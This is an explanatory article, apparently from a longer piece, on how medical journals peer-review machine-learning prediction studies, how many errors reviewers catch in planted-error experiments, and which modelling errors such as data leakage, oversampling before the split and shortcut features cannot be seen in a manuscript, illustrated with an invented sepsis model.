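# Peer review of machine-learning studies in medicine: why reviewers struggle to check models in depth

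## How does a medical journal review a machine-learning study?

In peer review, a journal editor asks outside experts to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Medical journals use it for all kinds of research papers, now including studies of machine learning, in which a computer program derives its own rules from past examples. Many of these studies present a clinical prediction model, which is a formula or program that estimates a patient's chance of having a condition now or developing an outcome later. The inputs may be blood tests, scans, genomic data or public health datasets. Such studies have been common in some specialties for years. Bluemke, Moy and colleagues (2020) reported that artificial intelligence, machine learning and radiomics (the extraction of numerical features from scans) made up about 25% of the papers that the journal *Radiology* had published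 in the previous year.

A machine-learning study usually has two or three reviewers, who are unpaid. They judge a written account of the model, and few of them run the code or open the data. An invented paper shows how this works in practice.

### The paper

Suppose a team at a university hospital wants to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The team collects the electronic records of 40,000 admissions, including 2,000 in which the patient developed sepsis. Its model uses the vital signs, blood tests and drug orders from a patient's first day to estimate the chance of sepsis over the next two days.

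The team builds the model on 30,000 admissions, the training set, and uses the other 10,000 as a test set to measure how well the model works. It keeps the two sets separate because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training patients and so perform better on them than it would on new patients. The European Society of Radiology advises people who read or review imaging studies to check that the image sets are clearly defined and do not overlap.

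The model reaches an AUC of 0.88 on the test set. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, the model might give risks of 80% and 30% to two patients who developed sepsis, and risks of 40%, 20% and 10% to three who did not. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it makes six pairs. The patient at 80% ranks above all three patients without sepsis, and the patient at 30% ranks above two of them. The model has ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC for these patients is 5/6, or about 0.83.

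The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving all five risks would leave it at 0.83, although a doctor would treat a patient at 40% differently from one at 80%. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If the model gives 200 patients a risk of about 20%, about 40 of them should develop sepsis. If only 20 do, the model overstates the risk twofold in that group, and its AUC may not reveal the error.

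All 10,000 test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same laboratory and the same habits of ordering tests. The invented team has not done external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a different place, time or source. This omission is not unusual. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 511 machine-learning conference papers from 2017 to 2019, in which only 23% of the healthcare papers used data from more than one institution.

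Data leakage happens when a model is trained on information it would not have in real use, which makes its measured performance better than its performance in practice. The drug orders in the sepsis study could cause leakage if some are for antibiotics that doctors prescribed after recognising sepsis.

### From submission to decision

Once a team submits its manuscript, the stages that follow differ little between journals. BMJ's *The peer review process*, which covers the publisher's own journals, is a typical description. A production assistant checks that the files are in order, then an editor considers scope, quality and fit, and can reject the paper at this stage. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors states in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that journals have no obligation to send a manuscript out for external review. Editors can have many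 papers to screen; The BMJ receives around 3,500 research papers a year. In *Introducing Radiology*, Cappelloni described how submissions to *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* grew until they tested the limits of an editorial team of working academics and clinicians, and how she then joined as a staff deputy editor with the time to evaluate each one.

If the sepsis paper passes, the editor looks for reviewers, and several people may decline before enough agree. BMJ requires at least two reports for most articles. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* also sets a minimum of two for primary research, but in exceptional cases it lets an editor act as the second reviewer or decide on a single report. Reviewers are rarely paid, but BMC Medicine's *Peer review policy* allows the journal to use an outside recruiter when it can't find enough reviewers, and reviewers found this way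 get a small honorarium.

The editor asks nine people to review the sepsis paper, and three accept: an intensive-care physician, a statistician and a machine-learning researcher. They would have two weeks at a BMJ journal, and the same at PLOS Digital Health, according to its *Guidelines for Reviewers*. They probably know who the authors are, but the authors are not told who is reviewing the paper. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* found this arrangement at 33 of the 38 medical journals in its survey.

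In the reviewers' reports, the physician doubts that the warning would arrive early enough to change treatment. The statistician wants a calibration plot and an explanation of how the team handled missing blood tests, and the machine-learning researcher asks how the team chose the model's settings. The editor requests a revision. Two months later, the team submits a revised paper with a letter answering each point. The same reviewers read the revised paper, and the editor accepts it.

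Reviewers advise the editor but do not vote on a paper. Springer's editors are not bound by reviewers' recommendations, and a single concern from one reviewer can be enough for them to reject a paper. PLOS Digital Health tells reviewers that its editors do not necessarily follow the majority and may consider material the reviewers never received. According to the ICMJE, an editor can withdraw an acceptance before publication if doubts arise about the integrity of the work.

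### What the reviewers can and cannot see

Each of the three reviewers receives the manuscript, its supplementary files and, at many journals, a completed reporting checklist. For a prediction model, the relevant checklist is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on what such a paper must state. In *How to peer review*, BMJ asks reviewers whether such documents match the manuscript. This comparison is useful, but the authors supply both the documents and the manuscript.

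The submission may also link to an online repository containing the team's code. Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy* allows reviewers to request the code if they need it for their evaluation, and some journals, including the Nature titles, require authors to submit it for review. Authors can withhold code if releasing it would expose patients' data.

Other things usually stay with the authors:

- The patient records. Without them no reviewer can recompute the AUC, or look at twenty admissions labelled "sepsis" to see whether the label is right.
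- The preprocessing, meaning the steps that turned raw records into a table the model could use. The team had to decide when sepsis began in each patient, what to enter where a test was missing and which admissions to drop. The manuscript may give all this a paragraph.
- The trained weights, which are the numbers inside the finished model. Only someone who has them can feed in a new patient and see what risk comes out.
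- The versions the team rejected. If it tried sixty models and reported the one that scored best on the test set, part of that 0.88 is luck, and the manuscript shows one model.

A reviewer can also ask for a study's raw data. In the survey of journal editors, 200 of the 210 who took a clear position would support such a request and pass it on to the authors. But about one in six of these supporters wanted a compelling reason first, such as a credible concern about quality, and few editors would make acceptance depend on the authors' response unless their journal already required data sharing. Only 40 of the survey's 322 participants edited medical journals, and 79% of the editors invited never took part, so support could well be weaker among editors in general.

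Mario Malički, who co-edits the journal *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, said in The Hospitalist's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?* that editors and reviewers would ideally see the raw data, or get a certificate that the authors' institution had inspected them, but "in the real world, of course, this does not happen". ICMJE notes that some editors do have an independent biostatistician analyse a clinical trial's data before they accept the paper. It also makes editors responsible for giving reviewers access to all materials that may be relevant to the evaluation. For a machine-learning study, one could read that as covering the code and the data, though the example ICMJE gives is supplementary material for online publication.

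### Who looks at which part

The editor of the sepsis paper chose three reviewers because no single reviewer could assess all of it. The physician can judge whether the definition of sepsis is sensible and whether anyone on a ward would act on the prediction. The statistician examines the sample size, missing values, calibration and the uncertainty around the AUC. The machine-learning researcher examines how the team divided the data and tuned the model, and whether it actually kept the test set separate.

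Few papers get such a well-matched panel of reviewers. Journals do not commonly keep biostatistics experts on hand for review, according to *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*. NEJM Evidence is among the more thorough journals, with a dedicated team that reviews every article containing statistical inference, according to its *Publication process*. The Lancet Group added technical review requirements in 2020, after the retraction of a COVID-19 drug study whose data supplier had refused to open its records. Papers built on large real-world datasets now need at least one reviewer who knows the dataset, The Hospitalist reported, and for "very large datasets" editors must obtain a review from a data-science expert in addition to the statistical review. The invented paper, with its 40,000 hospital records, would presumably fall under the first rule, but it is less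 clear whether its dataset would count as "very large".

Other journals may have no technical reviewer. Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues argue that most clinical journals, editors and reviewers are not necessarily prepared to judge whether a machine-learning paper presents a valid application, and they want every journal to appoint dedicated machine-learning editors and reviewers. The guidance that reviewers get can also be mostly clinical. The European Society of Radiology's *For reviewers* has a set of questions for AI papers about whether the model would affect the management of patients, whether the reference standard (the "true" diagnosis that the model learns from) is reliable, and whether the model was compared with a human reader or a clinical model. These are good questions that a radiologist can answer from the text, but none of them concerns the code.

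Dividing the work also means that reviewers can miss problems that take more than one kind of expertise to see. To spot the problem with the antibiotic orders, someone must know both that doctors on this ward prescribe those drugs once they suspect sepsis and that the orders went into the model with their original times. The physician knows the first fact and the machine-learning researcher might work out the second, but they write separate reports. Most editors in the survey did share the reports with all the reviewers of a paper, but only 2% encouraged reviewers to talk to one another. Springer does ask its reviewers to indicate any part of a paper that they could not fully assess, so the editor can at least see which parts no one has checked.

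### How machine-learning conferences do it

The machine-learning researcher on the panel probably learned to review at conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. These conferences review a large batch of papers together once a year, while a medical journal takes papers all year and reviews each at its own pace. The best-known conference is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Its *2026 Meeting Dates* set May 6 as the deadline for all full papers, July 22 for releasing all reviews to authors, August 10 for the end of discussion and September 24 for all decisions.

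Reviewers can achieve more at a journal than at a conference because a journal's timetable allows for revision before the decision. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) lets authors answer their reviews and report new results, but not revise the paper before the decision. The MLHC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the same rule at the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference. A journal editor could hold the sepsis paper for half a year until the team had tested its model at a second hospital, whereas a conference would have to accept or reject the paper as submitted.

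Machine-learning conferences also draw on a different pool of reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Many of the conference's reviewers are also submitting authors, and those who are late with their reviews temporarily cannot see the reviews of their own papers. These author-reviewers can usually read code, but few will have worked on a ward. MLHC addresses this by recruiting both machine-learning and clinical reviewers. The machine-learning reviewers have typically published at a comparable venue as first or last author, and the clinical reviewers must hold a medical degree or be training for one alongside a doctorate.

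Conference review does not guarantee that anyone checks the models. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code and lets reviewers run it, but warns them to use an isolated environment because nobody has vetted the code. It does not require reviewers to open the supplementary material. *Full paper review guidelines*, from MIDL, a conference on deep learning in medical imaging, likewise does not require them to read the appendix. NeurIPS reviewers do record how closely they looked by giving a confidence score from 1 to 5. By the form's own wording, even a score of 3, "fairly confident", means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

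### Advice or certificate?

A doctor at another hospital who reads that the published sepsis paper is peer-reviewed could interpret this in two ways. One is that three informed people read an account of the model and advised the editor that it was sound and worth publishing, while the authors remain answerable for the numbers. The other is that review certifies the result, so she can take the 0.88 as correct.

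Journals' policies describe peer review both as advice to editors and as validation of research. ICMJE says that review "helps editors decide which manuscripts are suitable for their journals", though it adds that the actual value of review is widely debated. PLOS Digital Health wants "an expert opinion" for its editors, and BMC Medicine's wording is similar, but BMJ gives reviewers an essential role in "validating the research submitted". Springer includes both purposes on one page, where it says that the primary purpose of review is to give the editor the information needed for a fair decision and that reviewers also "ensure that published research is valid, rigorous, and credible". The statistical reviewers at NEJM Evidence "make sure that the evidence presented supports the scientific claims". This promise is narrower than it may seem, because a careful reader can check from a manuscript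 whether the evidence presented supports the claims, but not whether that evidence is correct.

Peer review of a machine-learning study can only be advisory, because reviewers do not receive the records they would need to certify an AUC. Readers understandably want more than advice. Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues point out that readers of medical journals often cannot appraise a machine-learning article as they would a randomised trial, so they have to rely on someone else to check it. If reviewers cannot do this, the checking has to happen before submission or after publication. The Lancet now requires more than one author to have accessed and verified the data, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The ICMJE mentions that some people believe true peer review begins only on the day a paper is published, and it wants investigators to keep their data and analytic procedures for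 at least ten years so that they can still answer questions.

Reviewers still bear some responsibility for catching errors, even if they only give advice. In The Scientist's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, Malički asked how the journal's editors and reviewers, including a statistician, had missed problems that other researchers noticed as soon as the retracted COVID-19 study came out. Those researchers, like the reviewers, did not have the raw data.

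## What do reviewers comment on, and how many errors do they catch?

Most medical journals keep their reviewers' reports private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often reviewers miss problems visible in a manuscript. *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* looked for published reports among the 20 general medical journals with the highest impact factors in 2020, and found them only at The BMJ, BMC Medicine and PLOS Medicine. The evidence on reviewers' work therefore comes from the few publishers that make their reports available, and from experiments in which researchers planted errors in a paper and counted how many the reviewers found.

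### What reviewers write about prediction models

Many BioMed Central (BMC) journals publish reviewers' reports alongside the article. In *Peer review of prediction model studies in oncology needs improvement* (December 2025), Ma, MacCarthy and colleagues used these reports to study how reviewers assessed cancer prediction models published in BMC journals in 2021. All the models used regression, a family of statistical methods that typically gives each of a patient's measurements a weight and adds them up to estimate a risk. Two investigators read every report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They scored the reports with ARCADIA, a 13-item checklist for review quality, and recorded each report's length and which parts of the paper it discussed.

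The median report was 243 words, or about half a page, and lengths ranged from 0 to 677 words. If the three reviewers of the invented sepsis paper each wrote a report of median length, the team would get about 730 words of comment on a model built from 30,000 admissions.

Most of the reports (82.7%) concentrated on the methods or results, but only 38.5% evaluated the statistical methods, and 19.2% suggested a change to the statistics. A reviewer can comment on the methods without assessing the analysis, for example by asking how the hospital recruited its patients. Reviewers commented on presentation more often than on statistics, in 67.3% of reports. Fewer than a fifth of the reports dealt with the study's limitations, or with whether the model would work for other patients. Under 1% raised the availability of the data or departures from the protocol, the plan that researchers write before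 they begin. One reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline, and none checked that the paper followed one, although TRIPOD, the forerunner of TRIPOD+AI, had been available since 2015.

These percentages matter more because each paper has so few reviewers. If 61.5% of reports don't evaluate the statistics, then in about 38% of randomly chosen pairs (0.615 × 0.615), neither report does. Editors don't choose reviewers at random, though, and an editor who always invited a statistician would lower that figure considerably.

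Ma and colleagues conclude that the reviews lacked depth and that biased models could harm patients as a result. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. A count of topics doesn't show which comments each paper needed, and a reviewer who thought the analysis was sound would have had no statistical changes to suggest. A reviewer who checked the TRIPOD items and found them all present might not have mentioned it, or might have told the editor in a confidential note.

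The sample also covers only published papers, so it leaves out reviews that led to rejection, which were probably more critical and perhaps longer. The study looked at one publisher in one year, three years before TRIPOD+AI appeared. How the restriction to regression affected the results is less clear. Medical statisticians have used regression for decades, so the same reviewers probably would not have examined a neural network in more depth. But a paper about a neural network might have gone to different reviewers.

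### What reviewers notice in machine-learning papers

The editorial *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies* (El Emam et al., 2023) describes the criticisms that reviewers made most often in the first year of JMIR AI, a journal devoted to artificial intelligence in health. The editors went through the reviewers' comments on all the prognostic and diagnostic machine-learning papers submitted in 2022, whether or not the journal accepted them.

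Data leakage was one of the recurring problems. It can happen when some of a patient's observations end up in the training set and others in the test set. The invented sepsis paper is open to this criticism because its team split 40,000 admissions without grouping them by patient. A patient admitted three times could have two stays in the training set and the third in the test set. The AUC of 0.88 would then partly measure how well the model does on patients whose earlier records it was trained on. A reviewer who knows about leakage could raise the problem after reading one sentence of the methods.

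Reviewers also asked how authors had selected their sample. If 1,000 patients met a study's criteria and the authors used 500, readers need to know how those 500 differ from the rest. Authors often exclude patients because values are missing. Suppose doctors order fewer blood tests for milder cases and the sepsis team drops every admission with incomplete results. The model would then learn mostly from sicker patients, and it might do badly on a ward where most patients are less ill. According to the editorial, authors should report how many values were missing for each variable and how they handled them.

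Reviewers also asked about the model itself, including why the authors had chosen a particular technique. The editors suggest logistic regression, the standard regression method for yes-or-no outcomes, as a reasonable baseline for comparison. Reviewers wanted to know how the authors had tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that control how an algorithm learns, and how they had measured the tuned model's performance. They often asked authors to report the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the model raises an alarm. Many programs use 50% by default. In the sepsis data, only 5% of admissions led to sepsis, so even patients in real danger might get a predicted risk of 20% or 30%, and a 50% threshold would miss them.

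Authors often responded to such criticism by adding the weakness to their "Limitations" section without changing the study. El Emam and his co-authors accept this only where the problem was beyond the authors' control. They give the example of a test on donor lung tissue that predicts complications after a transplant. The test can't account for the recipient's immune response, because surgeons can't collect tissue right after the operation. The sepsis team's decision to divide its data by admission would not qualify, because the team could divide the data again by patient and rerun the analysis.

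The editorial shows that informed reviewers find methodological faults, including serious ones. The editors counted the comments to choose their topics but didn't publish the counts, so readers can't tell how often reviewers find such faults. The editors also couldn't know how many papers had the same faults without any reviewer noticing. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to put errors into a paper themselves.

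### The BMJ's planted errors

The BMJ ran such an experiment in the early 2000s, mainly to find out whether training improves reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) took three published reports of randomised trials, each comparing ways of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Of the 1,256 BMJ reviewers they assessed, 609 were eligible and agreed to take part (607 in a later analysis).

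The researchers randomly assigned these reviewers to three groups. One attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package with a CD-ROM, and a control group had no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training began. The second paper went out two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. The reviewers had three weeks for each paper and the BMJ's standard guidance, and they knew the papers were part of a study.

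*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, the later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports, from the same analysis, that reviewers did no better with minor errors, finding about one of the five in each paper. It also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for major errors on the first paper, which shows that reviewers varied a lot.

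In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. Chance alone should decide which treatment each participant in a randomised trial gets. If something else influences the choice, the groups may differ from the start. Courses on clinical trials teach students to check for this, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper noticed it, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect most major errors, especially errors about the context of a study.

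These counts may understate what the reviewers saw. A reviewer from another BMJ experiment, in which nobody found more than five of eight planted errors, made this point in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. The researchers would have counted at least five errors as missed, although the report gave the editors enough reason to reject the paper.

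Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking for errors once they had decided to reject the paper. But this can't explain most of the shortfall, because the reviewers who decided to reject found more errors than the others. Many reviewers also never reached that decision. Among those who went on to review a second paper, 30% did not recommend rejecting the first, compared with 42% of those who dropped out. The dropouts had also found fewer major errors (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for the later papers come from a slightly better group of reviewers.

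Training helped reviewers slightly for a short time. On the second paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group, a gain of about one error in nine. On the third paper, the trained groups still found more errors (3.37 and 3.18, against 2.71), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each group had done at the start and for the number of comparisons. Houghton writes that training produced no significant improvement in the trial, which is true of the third paper but not of the second.

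Two editors also rated the quality of each review on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would matter to a journal, but the self-taught group scored only 0.29 higher than the control group on the second paper. Training had a clearer effect on reviewers' recommendations, with 91% of the self-taught group recommending rejection of the third paper, compared with 74% of the control group. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per paper, not much longer than the 109 minutes untrained reviewers spent. A later Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

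### Do more reviewers catch more errors?

Journals use more than one reviewer, and a second may catch what the first missed. The BMJ's figures give a rough idea of how much this helps. If all nine errors are equally hard to spot, a reviewer who finds 2.58 of them has about a 29% chance of finding any particular one (2.58/9) and a 71% chance of missing it. Two reviewers working independently will both miss it about 51% of the time (0.713 × 0.713), so at least one will find it about 49% of the time. With three reviewers, the chance rises to about 64%, and together they would find between five and six of the nine errors. An editor who wanted a 90% chance of catching a given error would need seven reviewers.

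This calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, but in practice some errors are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose that three of the nine errors are easy and 60% of reviewers spot each one, while only 13% spot each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors (3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.13), but the second and third reviewers mostly find the same easy ones again. Together, the three reviewers catch 94% of the easy errors and 34% of the hard ones, or 54% of the total instead of 64%. In the worst case, no reviewer can spot six of the errors. Each reviewer then finds an average of 86% of the other three, and adding more reviewers can't raise the share caught above a third.

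Reviewers with different expertise can also find more errors together than the simple calculation predicts. For example, an editor might invite a clinician, a statistician and a machine-learning specialist to review a paper with three errors in each field. If each reviewer finds 86% of the errors in their own field and none of the others, each finds an average of 2.58 errors, no more than the average BMJ reviewer, but the panel finds 86% of all nine.

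| Share of the nine errors found | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard | 29% | 49% | 64% |
| Three easy errors and six hard ones | 29% | 44% | 54% |
| Six errors that nobody can see | 29% | 33% | 33% |
| Specialists in three separate fields | 29% | 57% | 86% |

The one-reviewer column is the same throughout, so an editor can't work out which row applies from the average of 2.58. The BMJ trial gives some sign of shared blind spots, since reviewers caught biased randomisation most often in all three papers and were weaker on context. Reviewers from one field may also share its mistaken beliefs. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur separates errors in a study from errors in the knowledge and beliefs behind it, and argues that effective review should detect both. Plain inconsistencies may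 be another blind spot. An editorial quoted in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Which row applies to a machine-learning paper probably depends on whom the editor invites. Three physicians who have never heard of data leakage will all miss it, and adding a fourth with the same gap won't help. The panel for the sepsis paper is closer to the bottom row, but that row assumes that every error belongs to a single field, and the problem with the antibiotic orders involves more than one.

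### Would reviewers do as well with a machine-learning paper?

Schroter and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to study designs other than randomised trials. There is reason to expect reviewers to catch fewer errors in machine-learning papers. Medical reviewers probably know the randomised trial better than any other design, and the researchers describe their test papers as straightforward accounts. They also chose topics relevant to every area of health care so that all the reviewers could follow them. A physician who reviews a machine-learning paper without having read about hyperparameters before has none of these advantages.

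Other features of the trial could have made the reviewers look worse than they would in ordinary work. The researchers sent everyone the same papers, whereas an editor would try to match reviewers to the paper. Some reviewers may have made less effort because they weren't judging a real submission, though others may have tried harder because they knew that someone would score their reports. The trial also measured reviewers one at a time, so it did not test what a journal catches once an editor has read all the reports and the authors have answered them.

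The planted errors were all in the manuscript, where a careful enough reader could find them. A machine-learning study can also have errors in its code or data that can't be seen in the text, and the BMJ's averages don't measure how often reviewers catch those.

Experimenters could run a similar test with a machine-learning paper by planting faults in a sound study of a prediction model. For example, they could divide the data by admission instead of by patient, include antibiotic orders among the inputs, or choose the alarm threshold on the test set. They could then send the paper to physicians, statisticians and machine-learning researchers, and record which faults each group found. This would show how far the groups miss the same faults, which the BMJ's averages can't show. If half of the reviewers also received the code and data, the experimenters could see how many opened the files.

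## Which modelling errors cannot be seen in the manuscript?

A methods section presents the steps of an analysis in whatever order is easiest to follow. The code may run them in a different order, which can invalidate the result of a prediction study. Suppose the sepsis team writes that it filled in missing blood tests, chose the 30 most informative variables and measured performance on 10,000 held-out admissions. This description would fit a sound study, but it would also fit one that chose the variables using all 40,000 admissions, including the 10,000 later used as the test.

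Most of these hidden errors are forms of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting variables using both sets, and leaving duplicates across the two. A fifth is using predictors that the model should not have. The remaining three concern test patients who don't match the study's claim: their data are older than the training data, they are related to the training patients, or the sample is skewed. Earlier writers did not count a skewed sample as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it also makes the measured performance too good.

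### Choosing variables before the split

The safe procedure is to set the test patients aside first and use none of their data to build the model. In small studies, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the patients into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. In each round, the data from the test part must also be kept out of every step of building the model.

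Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives a well-known example of selecting genes before cross-validation. Half of 50 patients have cancer, and their 5,000 gene measurements are random numbers unrelated to the disease, so any model's true error rate is 50%. If researchers pick the 100 genes that correlate best with cancer across all 50 patients, and only then cross-validate a model that uses those genes, the estimated error rate averages 3%.

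The result looks good because the genes were chosen using data that included the test patients. Among 5,000 random genes, about 2%, or 100, will by chance differ between the two groups by more than 2.33 standard errors. With 25 patients in each group, these genes differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average, and together they separate the groups almost perfectly. The test patients show these differences because they were part of the selection, but new patients would not.

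Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of lecture notes, describes a version with 200 people and the best 20 of 1,000 genes, and also gives an error rate of 3%. That figure seems to belong to the textbook's version. With about 100 people in each group, the chance differences between groups in the selected genes shrink to roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, and only 20 genes are selected, so a rough calculation puts the false error rate nearer 20%. The remedy in the notes is still right. If the team selects the genes afresh in each round, using only that round's training patients, the estimate returns to about 50%.

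Real studies have made this mistake. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes genomic analyses with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors, in which cross-validation gave error rates very close to zero. On samples held out from the whole process, the rates were 15% to 20% higher. In one dataset, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) could still get an error rate of zero after scrambling the labels, which left nothing to predict. An auditor can run the same test, but only with the code and the data. If the whole program still reports a good AUC after the auditor shuffles the outcome column, the program is leaking data.

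Experts disagree about whether preprocessing that ignores the outcome can safely use all the samples. Hastie and his co-authors consider it safe to start by keeping, for example, the 1,000 genes that vary most across all the samples. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that such steps can also bias the result. A reviewer who reads "we normalised the data" can't tell whether the team calculated the averages from the training patients alone or from all the patients, and may not know whether it matters.

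### The same patient on both sides

Suppose a team has five scans from each of 1,000 patients and randomly assigns 80% of the 5,000 scans to the training set and 20% to the test set. For any scan in the test set, each of the patient's other four scans has a 20% chance of being there too. The probability that all four are in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the chance that the model trained on at least one other scan of the same patient is 99.8%.

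If each patient has five scans and a random 20% of all scans go into the test set, the probability that all five of a patient's scans end up there is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. With 1,000 patients, every patient in the test set most likely also has scans in the training set. Even with two scans per patient, 80% of the test scans come from a patient whose other scan is in the training set.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) points out that a model can use this to recognise the individual instead of signs of the disease. If a manuscript's authors write that they split 5,000 images from 1,000 patients "at random by image", a reader can do the calculation above. If they write only that they "randomly split the dataset", someone has to compare the patient identifiers in the two sets.

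Splitting by patient may not be enough either. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of models that interpret digitised tissue slides with test sets drawn from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour samples. Overlap by hospital was always higher than overlap by patient, even where developers appeared to have removed the shared patients. If slides from one hospital look alike, a model can score better on them after training on others from the same hospital, and the audit did find inflated scores for several published models. A manuscript could truthfully state that no patient appeared in both sets and still report inflated scores.

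### Oversampling and the preterm-birth studies

Many diseases are rare in the data, and a model can score well by never predicting them. Teams often respond by oversampling, which means adding copies of the rare cases, or artificial cases that resemble them, until they are about as numerous as the other cases. This is legitimate if the team first splits the data into training and test sets and then oversamples only the training set.

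In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed what can happen when researchers oversample the rarer outcome before splitting their data into training and test sets. They looked at attempts to predict preterm birth from electrohysterography, which records the electrical activity of the uterus through patches on the abdomen. A public database holds 300 such recordings, each from a different pregnancy, of which 262 ended at term and 38 early. Doctors still find preterm birth hard to predict, yet many studies of these recordings reported near-perfect results.

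To balance the groups, a team has to add 224 artificial preterm recordings to the 38 real ones. If it then splits the data, about 85% of the preterm recordings in the test set will be artificial, and the model will have trained on many of the originals they came from. If the team made the artificial recordings by copying the originals, each recording would appear about seven times. By the same arithmetic as for the scans, a recording in the test set would almost certainly have another copy in the training set.

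Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies that used the database and sorted them by their apparent faults. Eleven seemed to have oversampled before the split. Eight had tested their models on a selected part of the data without justifying the choice, and two had cut recordings into segments, which could put pieces of one recording in both sets. Only three had a sound evaluation. The researchers rebuilt the eleven suspect studies, programming more than fifty signal features from the published descriptions. Where a detail was missing, they chose whatever made the original result look best. They concluded that near-perfect scores would have been very unlikely with correct oversampling.

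The three sound studies show roughly how well models perform without the error. One reached an AUC of 0.57, which rose to 0.60 with a new feature. The model in another detected 68% of the preterm births and correctly identified 71% of the term births. The third reported an accuracy of 89%, but predicting a term birth for everyone in its data would have given 86%. One of the strongest single features that Vandewiele and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.69. The recordings may therefore hold some information about preterm birth, but far less than the published scores suggested.

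A reviewer of the reanalysis called the errors quite obvious. Vandewiele and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, because so many of the studies had passed review at high-profile journals. Readers who knew what oversampling does could suspect the errors from the text of the papers, but confirming them took a public dataset and a lot of programming.

### Predictors that contain the answer

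Even a perfect split doesn't help if one of the predictors reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Any doctor would notice that in a list of predictors. The antibiotic orders in the sepsis study are harder to judge, because some patients receive antibiotics for other reasons.

Some flawed predictors look harmless in the manuscript. The sepsis team might list "highest lactate", a blood test that rises when organs are short of oxygen. This predictor is fair if the team took the highest value from the first day. But if its database query covered the whole stay, the model also uses tests that doctors ordered as the patient collapsed. Both versions would have the same name in the paper, and a reviewer could tell them apart only by checking the query or the timestamps.

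AI agents that build clinical models can now make this mistake too. *LeakBench* (2026) tests whether such agents use information that would not exist at the time of prediction. Outsiders can't fully repeat the tests because some of the records must stay with the hospital and the first version of the paper came without research code.

Medical images can also contain signs of the diagnosis. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung in which a chest drain is already visible. The drain is the treatment, so a model can score well by detecting drains, but undiagnosed patients won't have one. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes show marks that dermatologists drew beside the lesions. A hospital's equipment can leave subtler traces. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that failed on X-rays from a second hospital because the two hospitals produced their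 images slightly differently.

Researchers call these features shortcuts. A model can learn a shortcut even when the code has no bugs and the split is clean. To find a shortcut, someone has to look at the images, or test the model on patients without the drain or from another hospital. Leakage can make shortcuts harder to find. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-tumour scans, points out that a model can give the right answer for a memorised scan without using a shortcut. If the model has memorised all the test scans, the test will not show whether it also learned a shortcut.

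### Choosing the best result on the test set

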